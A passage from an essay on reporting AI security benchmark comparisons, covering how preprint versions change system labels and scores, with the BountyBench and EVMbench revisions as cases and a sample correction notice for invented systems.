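All three audits found missing run settings. Most papers reviewed in Frontier Lag don't report whether reasoning was on, most records in Evaluation Cards lack the temperature, and several of the CAGE 4 tables omit how the defender chose its actions. System names are often unclear too. "ChatGPT" and "H-MARL" can each refer to several systems, and Evaluation Cards had to match names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" across sources before making any comparisons.

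Published comparisons may omit seeds and spread just as often, but only one of the three audits, the one on CAGE 4, examined them. Ko and colleagues' figure of 15.1% for randomness suggests that the problem also exists in medicine.

The penalty for Restores, the discarded orders and the mismatch between seven agents and five are specific to CAGE 4. Naming the attacker matters on any benchmark where a defender faces a simulated opponent, but does not apply where an agent works alone to find a flag.

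## Changing a comparison between versions

Authors can repair many of these omissions after publication by posting a new version of the preprint. A new version can also change a system's name, a score or a conclusion that other people have already quoted. Those people need to know what changed and why to tell whether their own claims still hold.

### What a preprint server keeps

Many of the papers discussed so far are on arXiv, a preprint server. Its help page *Submission Version Availability* describes each public version as a permanent part of the scientific record. Each replacement gets the next version number and its own date. Authors must create a new version even to edit the comments beside a paper, but they can add a journal reference, report number or DOI (a permanent identifier) without one. Another help page, *To replace an article*, explains that a change made without a new version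 would appear to date from the previous version, which is "open to abuse".

Anyone can recover an earlier version, but most readers will see only the latest, because the server shows the newest version unless the link includes a version number. If a paper quotes a score from version 1 and the score changes in version 2, the quotation will look like a mistake to a reader who follows a link without a version number. Authors can prevent this by citing the version they read.

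Authors explain a change in the comments field, a short note displayed with the abstract. *To replace an article* says that they "should" give some reason there, and warns that readers will otherwise assume the worst. One of its sample reasons, "Revised argument in section 3, results unchanged", is a good model because it also says what stayed the same. But the page sets no minimum level of detail and names no penalty for omitting a reason. Authors can correct errors within the text instead of appending a list of them.

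Under *Policies for specific content types*, authors who post a new work as a replacement for an old one are also asked to either explain the major differences in the comments or combine the old and new texts in one document.

Authors who explain a change in the comments have to copy that explanation into each new version, or it is lost. After version 5, the preprint server also stops listing revisions in its daily emails, so fewer people will hear of a late correction.

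A company's web page may give readers much less information about changes. The EVMbench announcement, for example, has no note explaining why its figures differ from those first reported.

### Six edits to a comparison

The table below shows six ways in which authors might change a comparison. Alder and Birch are the invented systems from the first section.

| Edit | Example | Effect on the claim | Effect on papers that cited the old version |
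|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming the same configuration | "Birch Agent 4.0" becomes "Birch 4.0" | None | None, although a search for the old name may miss the new text |
| Narrowing a vague name | "Birch" becomes "Birch 4.0 with Model M" | The claim covers one configuration instead of all of them | A statement about Birch in general loses its support |
| Correcting a wrong name | "Birch" becomes "Birch Mini" | The claim about Birch falls, and one about Birch Mini replaces it | Any statement about Birch's score is wrong |
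| Replacing the run | Birch's score changes from 18 of 40 to 21 of 40 after a new run | The lead may shrink, grow or reverse | The old score was real but came from a different run |
| Rescoring | Birch's score changes from 18 of 40 to 21 of 40 after a grader repair | The lead may shrink, grow or reverse | The old score was wrong, and other scores from the same grader may be too |
| Rewording the claim | "Alder is the better hacker" becomes "Alder solved more of these 40 tasks" | The claim becomes narrower | The numbers stand, but the broader conclusion loses its source |

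If a new version of a paper changes a model's label but not its score, the change is ambiguous, as explained in the first section. The earlier version may resolve the ambiguity if it names the model elsewhere in the text.

A changed score under an unchanged label is just as ambiguous, because either a new run or a repaired grader can produce the new number. A new run of Birch affects only Birch's score, but a grader repair casts doubt on every score from the old grader, including scores that other teams published.

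A new run can also introduce bias, because it gives one system a second chance. Keeping the better of two runs inflates a score, just as publishing the best of several configurations does. If Birch solves half of 40 tasks on average, the higher of its two scores will be about 4.5 percentage points too high on average. Authors can avoid this by deciding to use the new run before they see its result, and by reporting both scores.

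Rewording is the easiest of these edits to miss. A reader who compares only the tables in two versions will find no difference, even if the authors have dropped a widely quoted sentence.

### A vague name made specific

BountyBench, the benchmark built from 40 flaws for which companies paid rewards, is a real example of a narrowed name. Its preprint (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has versions dated May, July and December 2025. Each agent had up to three attempts at a task, so the scores are closer to pass@3 than to pass@1.

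In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues compared five agents. They labelled the three they had built by model, as in "C-Agent: GPT-4.1". They labelled another "OpenAI Codex CLI", which names only the harness, but stated in the experiments section that it ran with OpenAI's o4-mini. Their launch post of 21 May 2025 included the same table without that detail, so anyone who read only the post could not tell which model had produced the scores.

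The July version added three agents and changed the label to "OpenAI Codex CLI: o4-mini".

| | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compared | 5 | 8 |
| Row label | OpenAI Codex CLI | OpenAI Codex CLI: o4-mini |
| Detect, Exploit and Patch scores in that row | 5.0%, 32.5%, 90.0% | 5.0%, 32.5%, 90.0% |
| Refusal rate for that agent | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Best Detect score | 5.0%, a tie of three agents | 12.5%, Codex CLI with o3-high |
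| Best Exploit score | 67.5%, custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 67.5%, custom agent with Claude 3.7 |
| Best Patch score | 90.0%, Codex CLI | 90.0%, Codex CLI with either model |
| Total value of Detect tasks completed | $5,855 | $9,700 |
| Total value of Patch tasks completed | $47,821 | $69,508 |

The scores and the refusal rate are identical, and the costs match after rounding. The first text had already named o4-mini, so the change made a vague label more specific rather than correcting a wrong name or revealing a hidden model.

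The edit still matters to people who cited the May version. "Codex CLI exploited 32.5% of the flaws" was a fair summary of the first table, but the July version gives 47.5% for the same harness with o3-high, OpenAI's o3 model at high reasoning effort, so the earlier figure now needs the model's name beside it. "Codex CLI patched 90% of the flaws" is true with either model.

The new agents, rather than the new label, changed the headline result for the Detect tasks. Three agents tied for first place in May, and Codex CLI with o3-high led in July with 12.5%. That lead is weak evidence because o3-high solved only 5 of the 40 tasks and o4-mini solved 2. Even if o3-high had solved both of o4-mini's tasks and three more, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.25.

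The dollar total for patching rose by 45% although none of the original five agents did any better. Zhang and colleagues add up the rewards across agents, so a flaw that several agents patched counts several times, and the total tends to grow with each agent added to the table. A reader who saw only the two totals might mistake the increase for progress in AI.

The new rows also strengthened one of the paper's arguments. In both versions, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI and Claude Code are good at patching because they come with tools for editing code. In the May version, they hadn't run any model setting in two harnesses, so the difference in patching could have come from the models. In the July version, o3-high patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex CLI and 35% in the custom harness. The model alone can't explain that gap, but the tools may not explain all of it either,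 because the custom harness also had a limit of 50 model calls.

The main text of the July version doesn't list any of these changes, so readers have to compare the two versions to discover that one row has a new label and three rows are new. The label "Claude Code" is unchanged, and readers still have to find its model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the experiments section.

The December version simply renames "OpenAI Codex CLI: o3-high" to "Codex CLI: o3-high". Nobody who cited the July version has to change anything because of this.

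### Two sets of figures for EVMbench

Peng and colleagues point out in a footnote that the figures in EVMbench's official paper and its preprint differ slightly. They found that the differences did not affect their own conclusions. They quote an exploit success rate of 72.2% from the official paper, while OpenAI's announcement now gives 71.0% for its best model and 117 vulnerabilities instead of 120.

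Removing one vulnerability, with no new runs, could explain the change from 72.2% to 71.0%. Suppose the exploit tasks originally covered 24 vulnerabilities and OpenAI averaged three runs. A score of 72.2% would then be 52 successes in 72 attempts. If OpenAI removed one vulnerability that the model had exploited every time, 49 successes in 69 attempts would remain, which is 71.0%. Peng and colleagues also quote an experiment from the preprint in which hints raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Those percentages equal 15 and 22 out of 23, the number of vulnerabilities that would remain. Other combinations of tasks and runs could produce the same percentages.

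Removing three vulnerabilities could change the ranking of agents on the detection tasks, depending on which agents had found them, as could removing the four entries that OpenZeppelin disputes. If two agents had each found 57 of the 120 vulnerabilities, but one had found all three of those removed and the other none, they would score 54 and 57 of 117, a gap of 2.6 percentage points.

Readers can't tell whether the lower count reflects OpenZeppelin's objections. A list of the removed entries would make this clear. It would also let others update older results without rerunning any agents, since Peng and colleagues have released their evaluation data.

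### A withdrawn benchmark

Authors can also withdraw a preprint. According to *Withdrawing an article*, this creates a new version that shows their reason but no full text, and the earlier versions stay available.

*SecReEvalBench* (Cui and Liu, 2025) compared how well five open-weight models resist malicious prompts. Cui and Liu posted the preprint on 12 May 2025, replaced it four days later and withdrew it on 19 September. In their comment, they attributed the withdrawal to a "major rework" that changed the title, content, experiments and "story", and said that all the authors agreed to withdraw.

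Readers can tell from the comment that the experiments changed, but not whether any of the original results were wrong. Someone who had quoted the comparison of the five models therefore can't tell whether to keep the claim. The comment also doesn't identify the reworked paper, so a reader would have to search for it without knowing its title.

The server's guidance is that authors who are updating a paper should post a replacement rather than withdraw it. A replacement would have suited the stated reason better, because it would have kept the old and new experiments in one version history. But withdrawal has the advantage that anyone who opens the page learns at once that the authors no longer stand behind the old text as it was. A replacement posted without explanation gives no such warning.

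### A model change notice

Some teams already report changes and differences between versions well. The developers of CVE-Bench published their grader repairs and the effect on scores, and Rice and colleagues described an error in their own scoring program and gave the figures before and after the repair. *CyberEvolver*, which lists CVE-Bench scores from different releases of the benchmark, states that the list is not a controlled ranking. This short label discourages readers from directly comparing a score on v1.0 with a score on v2.1.0.

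The notice below is an invented example of the same approach. In version 1 of a paper, the authors reported that Alder solved 24 of 40 tasks and Birch solved 18. They later learned that they had tested Birch Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, instead of Birch.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 2, 14 September 2026. Replaces version 1 of 3 June 2026. |
| Old label | Birch |
| New label | Birch Mini (1 May checkpoint), medium effort |
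| Old and new score | 18 of 40 in both versions |
| Reason | Our settings file selected Birch Mini. We copied the row label from our plan instead of from the logs. |
| Found by | A reader, who noticed that the reported cost was too low for Birch. We confirmed the error in the logs of all 40 attempts. |
| Runs or names | Only the name changed. We made no new runs and changed no verdicts. |
| Other rows | We checked every other label against the logs and found no further errors. |
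| Claim that stands | Alder solved 24 of the 40 tasks. |
| Claim that weakens | "Alder beats every other agent we tested." This is still true of our tests, but they no longer include Birch, the strongest rival we meant to test. |
| Claim that falls | "Alder beats Birch." We have not tested Birch. |
| Places changed | Abstract, main results table and conclusion. |

The notice includes the score even though it didn't change, because readers would otherwise have to open both versions to learn whether the authors had also rerun the system. The notice also covers other rows because the same mistake could have affected them. Authors who check only the row someone complained about will find errors only there, as with the audits of verdicts described earlier.

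The entries on claims take the most thought and are the most useful part for people who cited version 1. Suppose another team copied the 18 of 40 into its paper as Birch's score, solved 22 tasks with its own agent and announced that it had beaten Birch. That claim no longer holds either, and the notice gives the team enough information to see this. Copying baselines is common enough for this to matter in practice. The ACDZero paper, for example, took KEEP's score directly from the leaderboard.

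If the authors can't establish which system they ran, perhaps because they kept no logs, they should say so in the notice and withdraw the claims about both Birch and Birch Mini. If they instead chose the more likely name, the correction could also be wrong.

The authors should put the full notice on the first page or directly below the corrected table. A shorter form fits in the preprint's comments field: "One row label corrected: Birch should be Birch Mini. Scores unchanged. We withdraw the claim that Alder beats Birch." They should copy this short form into the comments on every later version so that it isn't lost. They also need to correct any blog post or project website where they published the old claim.

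### When one line is enough

Notices like this could discourage the corrections they are meant to document. An author who finds a wrong label has to trace the error, check the other rows and list the claims that no longer hold, all in public. Saying nothing avoids the work and the embarrassment. Some authors might also delay a correction so they can hide it in a larger revision.

This is a good argument against demanding a full notice for every edit, but not against explaining changes. An unexplained replacement can itself do harm if, as the server's guidance warns, readers assume the worst. Authors also have most of the necessary facts when they make a correction, while a reader reconstructing them later may need hours and may not have the logs. It makes sense to match the length of the notice to the damage the old version could do, judged by whether somebody who quoted that version accurately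 could now be making a false or unsupported claim.

By that test, one line in the comments is enough for these edits:

- correcting a spelling mistake or adding a reference;
- renaming a configuration, with the old name given once;
- narrowing a vague label, if the earlier text already named the model;
- adding new systems, if the old rows are unchanged and the line mentions any change in who leads.

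A reworded claim needs slightly more detail, with the old and new wording shown together so readers can judge what the authors no longer claim. A corrected name, a replacement run or a new set of verdicts needs the full notice even if the ranking doesn't change, because other people may have used the individual scores in comparisons the authors don't know about.

The July version of BountyBench would have needed only a short comment, such as "We added three agents. We also renamed 'OpenAI Codex CLI' to 'OpenAI Codex CLI: o4-mini'; its runs and scores are the same. Codex CLI with o3-high now leads on Detect. Dollar totals now cover eight agents instead of five."
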